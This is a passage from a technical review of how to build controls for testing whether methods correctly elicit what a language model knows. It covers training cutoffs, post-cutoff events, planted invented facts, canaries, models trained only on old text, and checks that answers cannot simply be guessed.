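An effective cutoff therefore shows which version of a text dominates a model's training data, and the newest version in that data may be years newer. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the known end of pretraining for 13 models and found an average error of 2.71 years. This is a harsh test because Cheng and colleagues designed the method to measure effective cutoffs, not the end of pretraining. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

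van Adrichem and colleagues propose using verb tense instead. They give the model a fragment such as "In 2019 there" and compare the probabilities of past forms ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the present and future forms win is the model's implicit current year. It differed from the end of pretraining by 0.85 years on average. This is a large improvement, but an error of ten months is still too big for choosing control questions.

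### Choosing the events

The safest starting point is the model's release date. Most models' weights don't change after release, so Paleka and colleagues treat that date as a strict upper limit on how recent the training data could be. A model can still get newer facts from other sources, such as the developer's system prompt or a search tool.

Starting at release leaves few events to ask about while the model is new, and an experimenter who waits for more may soon be studying a model that newer ones have replaced. Paleka and colleagues add that declared cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates. They recommend that experimenters who can't wait leave a buffer of a few months after the declared cutoff. The evidence for that length is mainly the ambiguous GPT-4o case, so a longer buffer is better where there are enough events. The buffer should start from the latest of the declared,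 self-reported and measured cutoffs. For GPT-OSS-120B, counting from the self-reported date would put the start almost three years too early.

Each event also needs a date, which should be when the answer first became public. This can be much later than the event. Pęzik and colleagues accepted a question for early 2022 about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 British census, which the public had only just gained access to. The answer can also become public long before a news story reports it. In February 2022 newspapers reported that Volodymyr Zelensky had voiced Paddington Bear in Ukrainian, but the film had come out years before, and Pęzik and colleagues rejected that question.

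They also rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022, and about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral, which officials had announced in advance. A model could answer the first from a calendar and the second from text written days before the event. Questions about sudden deaths, exact scores and unexpected resignations are better.

### A worked example from biomedical papers

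*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) applied most of these rules to scientific papers. It tests whether AI agents can reproduce published biomedical findings from public data, so the findings had to be ones the agents had not already read. Because the eight models had declared cutoffs from September 2025 (Qwen3.8 27B) to June 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5), Li and colleagues used only papers that first became public in July, August or September 2026, starting from 404,019 records in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

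A paper may be available before its journal publication date. One in an August issue may have been online as a preprint since March, early enough to be in the training data of a model with a June cutoff. Li, Karim and Gensbigler therefore dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on the journal's website or in print, and excluded 95 candidates because of earlier preprints. While building the search tools for their agents, they also found that some databases fill in missing months and days with a default, so a paper recorded only as 2026 appears as 1 January 2026. Sorting papers by these dates will put some of them in the wrong set.

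The main weakness of the selection is that it leaves almost no gap between the declared cutoff of the newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the first papers. For Qwen3.8 27B, the gap is nine months. Li, Karim and Gensbigler say that published cutoffs and publication dates don't prove that a model had no earlier exposure.

A recent finding can also be easy to predict. GPT-6 Sol, which was not one of the eight models, received only the research questions from 2,131 papers. It said it did not know 85% of the findings. But where a paper had found an effect, the model gave the correct direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. The figure was nearly the same for papers from July (85%), August (82%) and September (83%). If the model had seen the findings during training, its accuracy should have declined as the papers got further from the cutoff, so guessing is the more likely explanation.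 Experimenters can run the same month-by-month comparison on any post-cutoff set that covers several months.

These sets go out of date as newer models come out. The *BioStudyBench* papers, for example, will no longer be reliably unknown to models trained on data from after September 2026. Lai and Huang plan for this by keeping their old questions, which become pre-cutoff questions for newer models, and adding new ones about later events.

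### Why telling a model to forget is no substitute

If a model could ignore everything it learned after a chosen date, experimenters could use decades of past events instead of waiting for new ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this by telling three models, including GPT-4o, that their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about later facts, but only about 19.2% of the time when a later event influenced the answer and the question didn't ask about it. For example, a model told that its knowledge stops in 2018 should give 2020, the planned year, for the Tokyo Olympics. If it gives 2021, it is using what it learned about the pandemic.

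Models that reason before they answer did better on the indirect questions, with success rates of about 50% for OpenAI's o3 and 70% for DeepSeek-R1. Better instructions also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether historical events had ever occurred, with a simulated cutoff set to the year of the event or up to nine years before. They used only events that the model could date correctly without a cutoff. With a plain instruction, the model denied the event 72.0% of the time. When it first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, the figure rose to 89.5%, so about one answer in ten still revealed the event.

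Cutoffs are hardest to enforce when they fall shortly before the event. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the exact dates of about 300 unexpected events and counted only those that the model could date when it had no cutoff. With an explicit instruction not to use later information, GPT-4o still gave the real date 38.0% of the time when the cutoff was a week before the event, and 3.5% when it was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates were 97.7% and 71.7%. Asking the models to check their own answers usually worked better than the instruction, but GPT-4o's rate at one week was still 34.1%.

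These are mostly older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But a high success rate may not mean that a model is following the instruction. On one group of questions about the Vietnamese reform, all 16 models in *ViAdminShift* gave only the old answer at least 80% of the time when their instructions included a date from before the reform. Twelve of them did so at least 89% of the time with no date, so the instruction explains little of their success. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, did respond to the date.

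Even a model that perfectly followed an instruction to forget events after a chosen date would retain what it had learned about them, because the instruction only changes what the model says. When van Adrichem and colleagues told a version of OLMo 2 1B what year it was, after tuning it to use such information, it repeated the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched the new year in only 1.7% of cases. If a verbalizer read a later event from an instructed model's activations, it would be reporting real knowledge. A model trained only on text from before the chosen date would not have learned about later events.

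## Keeping chosen facts out of one model's training

Training a whole model on old text is an expensive way to keep facts from it. An experimenter can do the same thing on a small scale by inventing a few hundred facts and splitting them at random into two halves. One copy of an existing model then trains on one half, and a second copy trains on neither. An honest elicitation method should give these results:

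| | Facts in the taught half | Facts in the withheld half |
|---|---|---|
| Taught model | Reports the fact | Reports no knowledge |
| Untaught copy | Reports no knowledge | Reports no knowledge |

Once direct questions have confirmed which facts the taught model learned, its results on the taught half serve as the matched known set. The other three cells are known-unknown controls. If a method finds taught facts in the untaught copy, they must have come from lucky guesses or from the method itself, as may have happened with the verbalizer in the Brixuna experiment. If it finds withheld facts in the taught model, it may be detecting some other effect of the training. For example, training on a thousand invented biographies also teaches a model what such biographies look like, and a truth probe could respond to that familiarity as if it were knowledge of the people in the withheld half. The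 untaught copy's results on the withheld half give the rate of lucky guesses before any teaching.

A single figure can combine all four cells:

(taught model on taught half − taught model on withheld half) − (untaught copy on taught half − untaught copy on withheld half)

The second bracket corrects for one half being easier to guess than the other. If the budget allows, a third copy can train on the half that the first copy was not trained on. Every fact is then known to one model and unknown to another, so differences between the facts cannot explain the result.

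### Why the split should be random

If an experimenter instead looks for real facts that a model happens not to know, those facts will usually be more obscure or more recent than the ones it knows. An elicitation method can then distinguish the two sets by their obscurity or recency, without detecting any knowledge.

Researchers ran into this problem in membership inference, the task of working out whether a text was in a model's training data. Many tested their methods on texts from before and after a model's cutoff. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that anyone can sort such texts without using the model, by judging whether each dates from before or after 2023. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported success of these methods on language models is largely an artefact of how researchers built the two sets. Assigning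 each fact to a half by coin toss avoids this problem, because the halves then differ only by chance.

Random choice can also fix the odds of a lucky guess. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, prove a bound for cases where someone draws the true answer at random from a list of N candidates, independently of the model's training:

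Pr(true answer is among the model's top k, given that the model did not learn it) ≤ k/N

Suppose an experimenter picks an invented person's birthplace at random from a list of 200 towns. A model that hasn't seen the result has a 5% chance of ranking the right town in its top ten, even if it strongly prefers some towns, because the draw doesn't depend on its preferences. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know what else the developer put in the training data. Real events after a training cutoff have no such bound, because nobody drew their outcomes at random from a list.

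The bound fails if other documents in the training data reveal the answer. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and that a developer then removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from a model's training data. The model would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability in the text than a rejected alternative such as "Leo Osborne", because its training data would still include reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books.

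### Canaries and exposure

The practice of planting random information in training data comes from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether text-predicting models memorize secrets such as credit card numbers. They added sentences called "canaries" to the training data, each with a fixed form and a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked the inserted number against all the other nine-digit numbers they could have inserted.

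A small model trained on financial news ranked the canary first out of a billion candidates. The runner-up, 281265117, differed by one digit and had about a fifteenth of the canary's probability. But after the words "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, so someone who simply asked for the number would have received a wrong answer.

Carlini and colleagues turned the rank into a score called exposure:

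exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the canary)

With 1,024 candidates, a canary has an exposure of 10 − 0 = 10 in first place, 10 − 3 = 7 in eighth, 10 − 9 = 1 in 512th and 10 − 10 = 0 in last. A model that learned nothing about the canary is equally likely to rank it in any place, so the median exposure is about 1 (Jagielski, 2023, *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*). The average over many unlearned canaries is higher, about 1.44, because the logarithm gives much higher exposures to the few that rank near the top by chance.

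Under the bound from Zhang and colleagues, an exposure of e or more has a probability of at most 2^−e if the model learned nothing. For example, an unlearned canary ranks in the top eight of 1,024, which is an exposure of 7 or more, with a probability of at most 8/1,024, or 2^−7.

Exposure is still used, for example in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026). The paper attaches codes to the examples in a model's later training, then measures memorization both by generating responses and by ranking the true code against others. The ranking can detect slight learning even when the generated responses show none.

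Canaries are useful as known-unknown controls because nobody can guess them, but they test memorization of an exact string rather than knowledge. More recent work therefore plants biographies, news stories and other realistic text.

### Models with facts planted in pretraining

Experimenters usually teach facts to a finished model, because pretraining a new one is expensive. But a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, and a method that finds facts added later may not find earlier ones. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) released pairs of models that avoid this problem. Both models in a pair have the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers), either 1 or 8 billion, and train on the same 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. One also trains on planted passages, test questions and biographies.

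Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. The texts with a count of zero form the withheld set. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched a planted text.

The templated biographies suit a known-unknown control best because they describe made-up people. Each biography gives nine attributes, including a birthday and a long random identifier. The test questions and book passages are real, so a model may have learned their content from other text even if it never trained on them. Some biographical attributes are still partly guessable, because Wei and colleagues chose names to fit nationalities.

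Planting a text doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. To measure memorization, Wei and colleagues checked how well the model's loss, its average error in predicting a text, separated planted biographies from withheld ones. They report the chance that a randomly chosen planted biography looks more familiar than a randomly chosen withheld one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the largest model the results were:

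| Times planted | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from withheld biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An experimenter who counted every planted biography as known would blame elicitation methods for missing facts that the model had barely learned. Smaller models given the planted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. At high repetition counts, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies was better at answering questions from the name alone than one trained on exact copies, so paraphrases seem a better choice for teaching facts that an elicitation method should find.

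These models took about 200,000 hours of processor time. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduces the computation per experiment by running ten experiments in a single training run. One of these teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model about fictional entities. The untaught copy is OLMo-2-1B, an existing model that had nearly the same training without the planted data. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measures the probability the model assigns to the planted facts and adjusts how often they appear. The final model answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly, so most of the questions would still be unsuitable for a matched known set.

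When experiments share a training run, one experiment's data could spoil another's control by affecting what the model knows about the withheld facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such effects by briefly training a partly trained model on each experiment's data and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects between experiments. The same test did find significant effects between ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points.

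*Gaperon* (2025) provides a family of larger open models, with up to 24 billion parameters, whose pretraining data includes 130 invented knowledge entries. Its developers left the study of those entries to later work.

### When teaching one half improves answers about the other

The design assumes that training on the taught half reveals nothing about the withheld half. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a similar assumption with FictionalQA. GPT-4o wrote 15 documents about each of 100 invented events, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts, and 7,500 questions about them. Removing duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents left 3,036.

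They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of 5% documents covering two thirds of the events and 95% ordinary web text. They tested it with four-option questions about all the events.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about taught events | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Questions about withheld events | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose almost as much on events the model had never read about as on the taught events, so looking only at the taught events would overstate how many facts it had learned. With unrounded figures, the four-cell calculation gives (45.31 − 43.44) − (31.91 − 30.51), or about 0.5 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size with 1,984 taught questions and 1,052 withheld ones. A control group that trained only on web text did not improve, so the fictional documents must have caused the gain.

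The answer options suggest how the model could improve on withheld questions. In one question about a withheld event, the model had to choose who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon" from "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". It chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" after. It could have learned from the other stories that discoverers in this corpus have names, without learning anything about Bright. "Western and Eastern", an odd phrase that appears among the options for about a third of the questions, was the model's original choice in 54 of the 183 withheld questions that it newly got right. Learning to reject that phrase can't explain the other 129, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no unusual overlap in names or words between the taught and withheld material that would explain them.

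Shared characters and events would make the problem worse. Two FictionalQA questions ask where someone first tested the "Ring of Silence Protocol" and where someone first built a "sound-absorbing moat". They come from different documents about the same event, and the answer to both is Lake Ypsilon. If an experimenter put one question in the taught half and the other in the withheld half, the model could truthfully report an answer that the control would count as false. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues withheld single documents but taught models others about the same event, the models became better at predicting the withheld text than when the whole event was withheld. Experimenters should therefore assign each event entirely to one half, and give the two halves separate characters and places.

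### Invented events in the future

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sets its invented events between 2030 and 2035. One is Typhoon Kael, which hits Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. Because the events lie in the future, they rarely contradict anything the model already knows. People checked all the generated entities for consistency and edited about 35% of them.

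Zheng and colleagues taught 542 of these facts to three small models, then asked 258 questions that the models should decline to answer. The questions cover untaught events between 2030 and 2035, events after 2035, and details about the taught events that were not in the training, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane.

An untaught event from 2033 is probably a harder test than one from 2037. The taught model knows of other events in 2033, so the date alone gives it less reason to decline, whereas its training contained no events from 2037. Details missing from a taught event may be harder still, because the model knows the event itself. The main results combine all of these questions:

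| Share of questions declined | Before teaching | After teaching only the events | After adding general training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Llama and Olmo became more willing to answer questions about things they had not learned, even though 40% of the question-and-answer pairs in their event training rewarded declining. Adding general examples of good and bad answers reversed the change for Llama, but only slightly for Olmo. Teaching can therefore change how readily a model answers as well as what it knows, and an experimenter needs to compare the results with those of an untaught copy to detect this. Even the original rates of declining may overstate how well the models recognize what they don't know, because any current model can infer from the date alone that it cannot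 know the answer to a question about 2034.

### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a certain date withholds facts about all later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections.

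Old books can contain later additions that carry new information, so Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and similar material. They also avoided ordinary training conversations, which are full of modern knowledge, when teaching the model to follow instructions. Instead, they built each answer from a source passage dated before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

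To test for leaks, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. They first measured how improbable each event's description and year were under the model, using a measure closely related to perplexity. Improbability began to rise for events around the cutoff, but it stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably covered all the events. This suggests that the cutoff is real, but a few leaked events can go unnoticed in an average.

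Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the model to explain each event and give its year. They left out descriptions that contained a year, and kept the 1,744 questions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, answered correctly. Gemini then marked the model's answers in two ways. The strict mark requires the right year and correct information that isn't in the description, while the relaxed mark doesn't require the year.

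| | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, no instruction training | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, with instruction training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

For TypewriterLM, 0.1% is one question out of 1,168. This low rate offers limited reassurance, because even the best version recalled only 6.2% of earlier events under the same strict scoring. Some answers counted as correct under the relaxed scoring may be guesses, since the question describes the event and a model can often add something true.

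Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, gives a stronger test because it recalled about a third of earlier events. It got none of 1,025 later events right under strict scoring. However, Luo and colleagues report that it correctly names the American president in 1936, which they count as a leak. The answer could also be a guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930.

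They also traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated volumes. The library's main date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so volumes printed decades after 1913 passed the filter.

Models like these offer thousands of real unknown facts, but the split between known and unknown facts isn't random. Later events differ from earlier ones in vocabulary and subject, and an elicitation method might respond to those differences. Luo and colleagues mention other families of models with a separate version for each annual cutoff between 2000 and 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Two versions with consecutive cutoffs come closer to a taught model and an untaught copy, because they should differ mainly by one year of text.

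## Checking that the answers cannot be guessed

If Talkie-1930 only guessed who would be the American president in 1936, it used contextual inference, which means working out or guessing an answer from the question's wording and general knowledge without having learned it. An experimenter who overlooks this can mistake a good guess for a leak. Contextual inference also makes errors harder to define, because a method that reports the guess may be describing something the target model really expects.

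### Names that suggest the answer

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly answered French for Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. BERT seems to have based its answers on how the names sound, including the correct one for Marais.

To see how much this helped BERT in general, they removed questions with helpful names from LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' 2019 set of fill-in-the-blank questions. One filter deleted a question if the answer was part of the name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". For another, they prompted BERT for the language, country or city in which each part of a person's name was common, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native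 language and 56% of those about nationality.

With both filters, BERT's average score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The names explain most of this drop, because a variant that received a learned vector in place of each name scored about the same without the filters (29.1%) as with them (28.2%). If the remaining questions had simply been harder, the variant's score should have dropped sharply too.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, checked the training data instead. For each fact that a multilingual version of BERT got right in a given language, they searched the Wikipedia text in that language for a passage containing both the subject and the answer. Many of the facts without such a passage were easy to guess, for example that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D, or that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean. Others were not easy to guess,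 such as which network first aired *Crime & Punishment*. The model may have learned those from text in another language, so failing to find a fact in one language's text is not enough to show that the model doesn't know it.

Newer models may use similar clues. *NameBERT* (2026) examines GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 factual questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o's wrong names suggested nationalities with much the same overall distribution as those of the right people, though individual names may not have matched. This is what one would expect if the model took the nationality from the question and made up the rest. In that case, giving partial credit for nationality would reward guesses.

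### Few possible answers

A question with two possible answers is easy to guess. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) gave six models forecasting questions such as "Will ChatGPT reach 1 billion users?" and counted only questions that opened after each model's recorded cutoff. Without a search tool, the models answered between 53% and 67% of these correctly.

Open-ended questions can have the same weakness if a few answers are much more common than the rest. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT's results on LAMA with its results on a new set of questions, which covers the same 41 types of fact but uses every answer to a given type of question equally often. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. On the new set, the five most common true answers to each type of question covered about 8% of cases, but the five answers BERT gave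 most often still made up 52% of its replies. Part of the drop may reflect rarer answers that BERT had less chance to learn, but its mix of replies had hardly changed to match the new questions.

Cao and colleagues also found that a less accurate wording could raise the score. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, BERT gets 11.0% right with the phrase "used to work in" and 40.3% with "was born in". The second phrase is about birthplace, but the places BERT predicts for it happen to match the answer key better. An experimenter who tries several wordings and keeps the highest-scoring one may therefore be selecting for guesses.

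### Trends and calendars

A model can often guess an answer correctly by assuming that nothing has changed. One question template in ForecastBench, a regularly updated collection of forecasting questions, asks whether a given swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date. A model that knows who held the record at its training cutoff can say yes and will usually be right.

This kind of knowledge goes out of date, so guesses based on it get worse as events get further from the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half. The models had finished training before the outcomes existed, so leaked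 outcomes, which would produce the same pattern, do not explain the difference.

Zhang and Stadie prove that one cannot tell remembered outcomes from legitimate background knowledge using only a model's forecasts, the outcomes and their dates. Suppose a model's average squared error on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without memorized outcomes, the error might have been anything from 0.15 to 1, and adding more questions does not narrow that range. This limits the month-by-month comparison on *BioStudyBench*. GPT-6 Sol's steady accuracy there is consistent with guessing, but a decline would not have proved a leak.

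Their main remedy is a second model that cannot have learned any of the outcomes. The experimenter compares how much each model's score changes over time and attributes the difference to leakage. The second model can be less capable overall, but it must benefit as much as the first from recent background knowledge. If it is too weak to use that knowledge, the experimenter will mistake the first model's ordinary advantage on recent questions for leakage.

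A model can infer part or all of an answer about an event after its training cutoff if the event follows a fixed schedule. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) compiled 40 true claims about eight events that they treated as later than October 2023, the training cutoff of GPT-4o-mini. One claim is that Congress certified Donald Trump's victory on 6 January 2025. The model couldn't have learned who won, but it could infer the date because American law sets when the electoral votes are counted. Another is that the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos was the 54th annual meeting, which a model could work out by adding one to the number for 2023.

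### Questions that give away their own answers

Researchers often test a model's forecasting by backtesting, which means asking it to predict, from the standpoint of an earlier date, events whose outcomes the researchers already know. Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can reveal the outcomes. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is no.

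Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found it in at least 3.8% of one dataset, whose questions all had outcomes between June 2023 and January 2024. One of its questions, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", could have been included only if the answer was yes. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason. To avoid this, they recommend using a question only if the researcher could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. The Queen Elizabeth question fails this rule until 2026.

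Questions written after an event can give away the answer. Dai and colleagues had a language model turn news articles into forecasting questions. One asks whether somebody will discover a body in a trash can on one block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Another asks whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases, a number that could only have come from a later report. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific in this way, though they describe the figure as subjective.

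They also checked whether the wording gave away the answers by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the dataset and testing it on later ones. They gave it no news articles, and its original training ended years before the events.

| Questions | DeBERTa's accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, yes or no | over 80% | 50% |
| Dai and colleagues, four options | up to 80% | 25% |
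| Four options, rewritten with a newer model and better instructions | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold, a prediction market | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 55% | 50% |

These results show how much information the wording contains, but not how much of it a target model would use. DeBERTa was trained on thousands of similar questions, whereas a target model would have to infer without that training that strangely specific questions tend to have the answer "yes". It may still infer this, especially if it identifies that the questions were written from news reports.

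A similar problem can arise with questions that don't have yes-or-no answers. The question "Which company recalled apple juice because of arsenic in August 2024?" reveals that there was a recall. If a verbalizer then reports that the target knows about an apple juice recall, it may only be repeating information from the question.

### Asking the model what it knows

An obvious check is to ask the target model whether it knows the answer. Guo and colleagues needed false claims about events that GPT-4o-mini didn't know, to test whether a briefing on common persuasion techniques helps people and models judge unfamiliar claims. They first asked the model when each of 20 candidate events happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and which specific facts it could recall. They kept the eight events for which it reported no reliable knowledge, recalled no facts and gave the lowest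 confidence.

In the second stage, they showed the model 800 false claims that GPT-4o had written about these events. The model had to give a verdict on each claim and say what it based the verdict on.

| Basis the model reported | False claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known type of conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Specific facts from training | 1 |

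The share of claims that the model had no basis for judging ranged across events from 17%, for the World Economic Forum, to 63%. The Forum has long attracted conspiracy theories, and a model can reject the claim that it implants microchips in people without any information about the Davos meeting. The second stage therefore improves on checking only the event, because the model had some basis for judging about half of the claims even though it reported no knowledge of any of the eight events.

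The model's reports were also somewhat related to its performance. Guo and colleagues had it rate the believability of 240 of the false claims and the 40 true ones from 1 to 7. Without a briefing, it rated the true claims 1.27 points higher than the false claims it had judged from general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than the false claims for which it had reported no basis.

Even so, a model's report that it doesn't know about an event is weak evidence that it doesn't. One of the eight events was Project 2025, a conservative plan for the American government. Three of the five true claims about it concern facts from 2022 or earlier, including who founded it and who its first director was. Those facts were public well before GPT-4o-mini's cutoff in October 2023, so the model may have read about the project even though it reported no reliable knowledge of it.

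Results from a second model give more reason for doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a training cutoff of January 2025, after the 2024 events in the study, but it reported no basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims, almost as many as GPT-4o-mini's 108. Guo and colleagues point out that GPT-4o made up these claims, so a model could know the event and still have no basis for judging them. If so, a "no basis" answer cannot confirm that the model doesn't know the event.

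The model's reasoning is no safer as evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that a model may know later facts without mentioning them in its reasoning. A check of the reasoning can also find leaks where there are none. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) built a system that looks for leaked facts in models' explanations and weights them by their influence on the prediction. On 827 questions about outcomes from after every model's cutoff, the system still attributed between 0.2% and 0.6% of the weight to leaked facts when the models had no search tool. The models had invented most of these facts, such as a policy announcement with a later date.

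Selecting events by the model's own report also spoils a control on direct questioning, for the same reason as dropping invented names that the model accepts as real. The twelve events that Guo and colleagues dropped aren't a problem for their purposes, because they were recurring subjects, such as COVID-19 and climate change, that the model already had plenty of knowledge about.

### Measuring what can be guessed

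A better check is to give the questions to a model that had no opportunity to learn the answers and count how many it gets right. The model can be the untaught copy for withheld facts or an older model for recent events. An older model may guess fewer answers correctly than the target could, because its background knowledge is less current. The experimenter should instruct the guessing model to answer every question, because a model that says "I don't know" might have guessed correctly.

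The guessing model should also answer the questions with the names removed. The difference between its scores with and without the names shows how much the names help. Cao and colleagues removed names in a test of BERT, for example by blanking out the person in "Steve Jobs was born in". For more than half of the fact types, the correlation between BERT's answers with and without the names was above 0.6.

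Suppose an experimenter invents 100 people with names that suit their countries. Twenty-eight are French, and eight come from each of nine other countries. The target model never trains on any of them, but a verbalizer reading its activations gives the right country for 63. Before treating this as a leak, the experimenter measures how many countries a model can get right by guessing.

| What the guesser has to go on | Correct out of 100 |
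|---|---|
| The list of ten countries, one picked at random | 10 on average |
| The question without the name (it always answers France) | 28 |
| The whole question | 60 |
| The whole question, with the countries shuffled among the people | about 14 |

The verbalizer gave 63 correct answers, only three more than the guessing model's 60, and that difference could easily be luck. If the baseline were random choice among ten countries, the excess would be 53.

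The experimenter can also exclude guessable questions, as Poerner and colleagues did. Suppose the verbalizer correctly answered 57 of the 60 questions the guesser got right, plus six of the other 40. Excluding the 60 leaves a score of six out of 40, which isn't clearly above chance. The guesser's answer is wrong for all 40, so a random choice among the other nine countries would get four or five right. Which questions are excluded also depends on the model used as the guesser, because another model may associate the names with different countries. It is safer to exclude every question that at least one of several models can guess.

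Shuffling removes the clue in the name, which is why PersonaQA, a set of invented people by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, has a shuffled version. In the example, a guesser that relies on the names now gets about 14 right (28 × 0.28 + 9 × 8 × 0.08 = 13.6), if it guesses each country as often as it appears in the key. But answering "France" every time still scores 28, because shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is. If the experimenter instead assigns ten people to each country at random, every strategy averages ten. Replacing the ten countries with 200 towns, drawn at random for each person, reduces the average to 0.5. So it is better to build a set from arbitrary answers than to correct a guessable one afterwards.

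Experimenters cannot redraw the outcomes of real events, but forecasts made shortly beforehand show how predictable those outcomes were. If a prediction market gave the eventual outcome a 90% chance, a correct answer is poor evidence of a leak. An outcome that traders considered unlikely makes a better question, as long as the experimenter expects most guesses to be wrong and counts confident wrong answers as well as right ones.

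The wording can also reveal which questions belong to the unknown set, even if it doesn't reveal their answers. The experimenter can test for this by training a simple classifier to tell the known questions from the unknown ones by their text alone. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the texts from before the cutoff in one dataset, while wrongly including 5% of the later ones. The best method that used a language model had identified 43.2%. Even texts written one month apart can differ in recognizable ways. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

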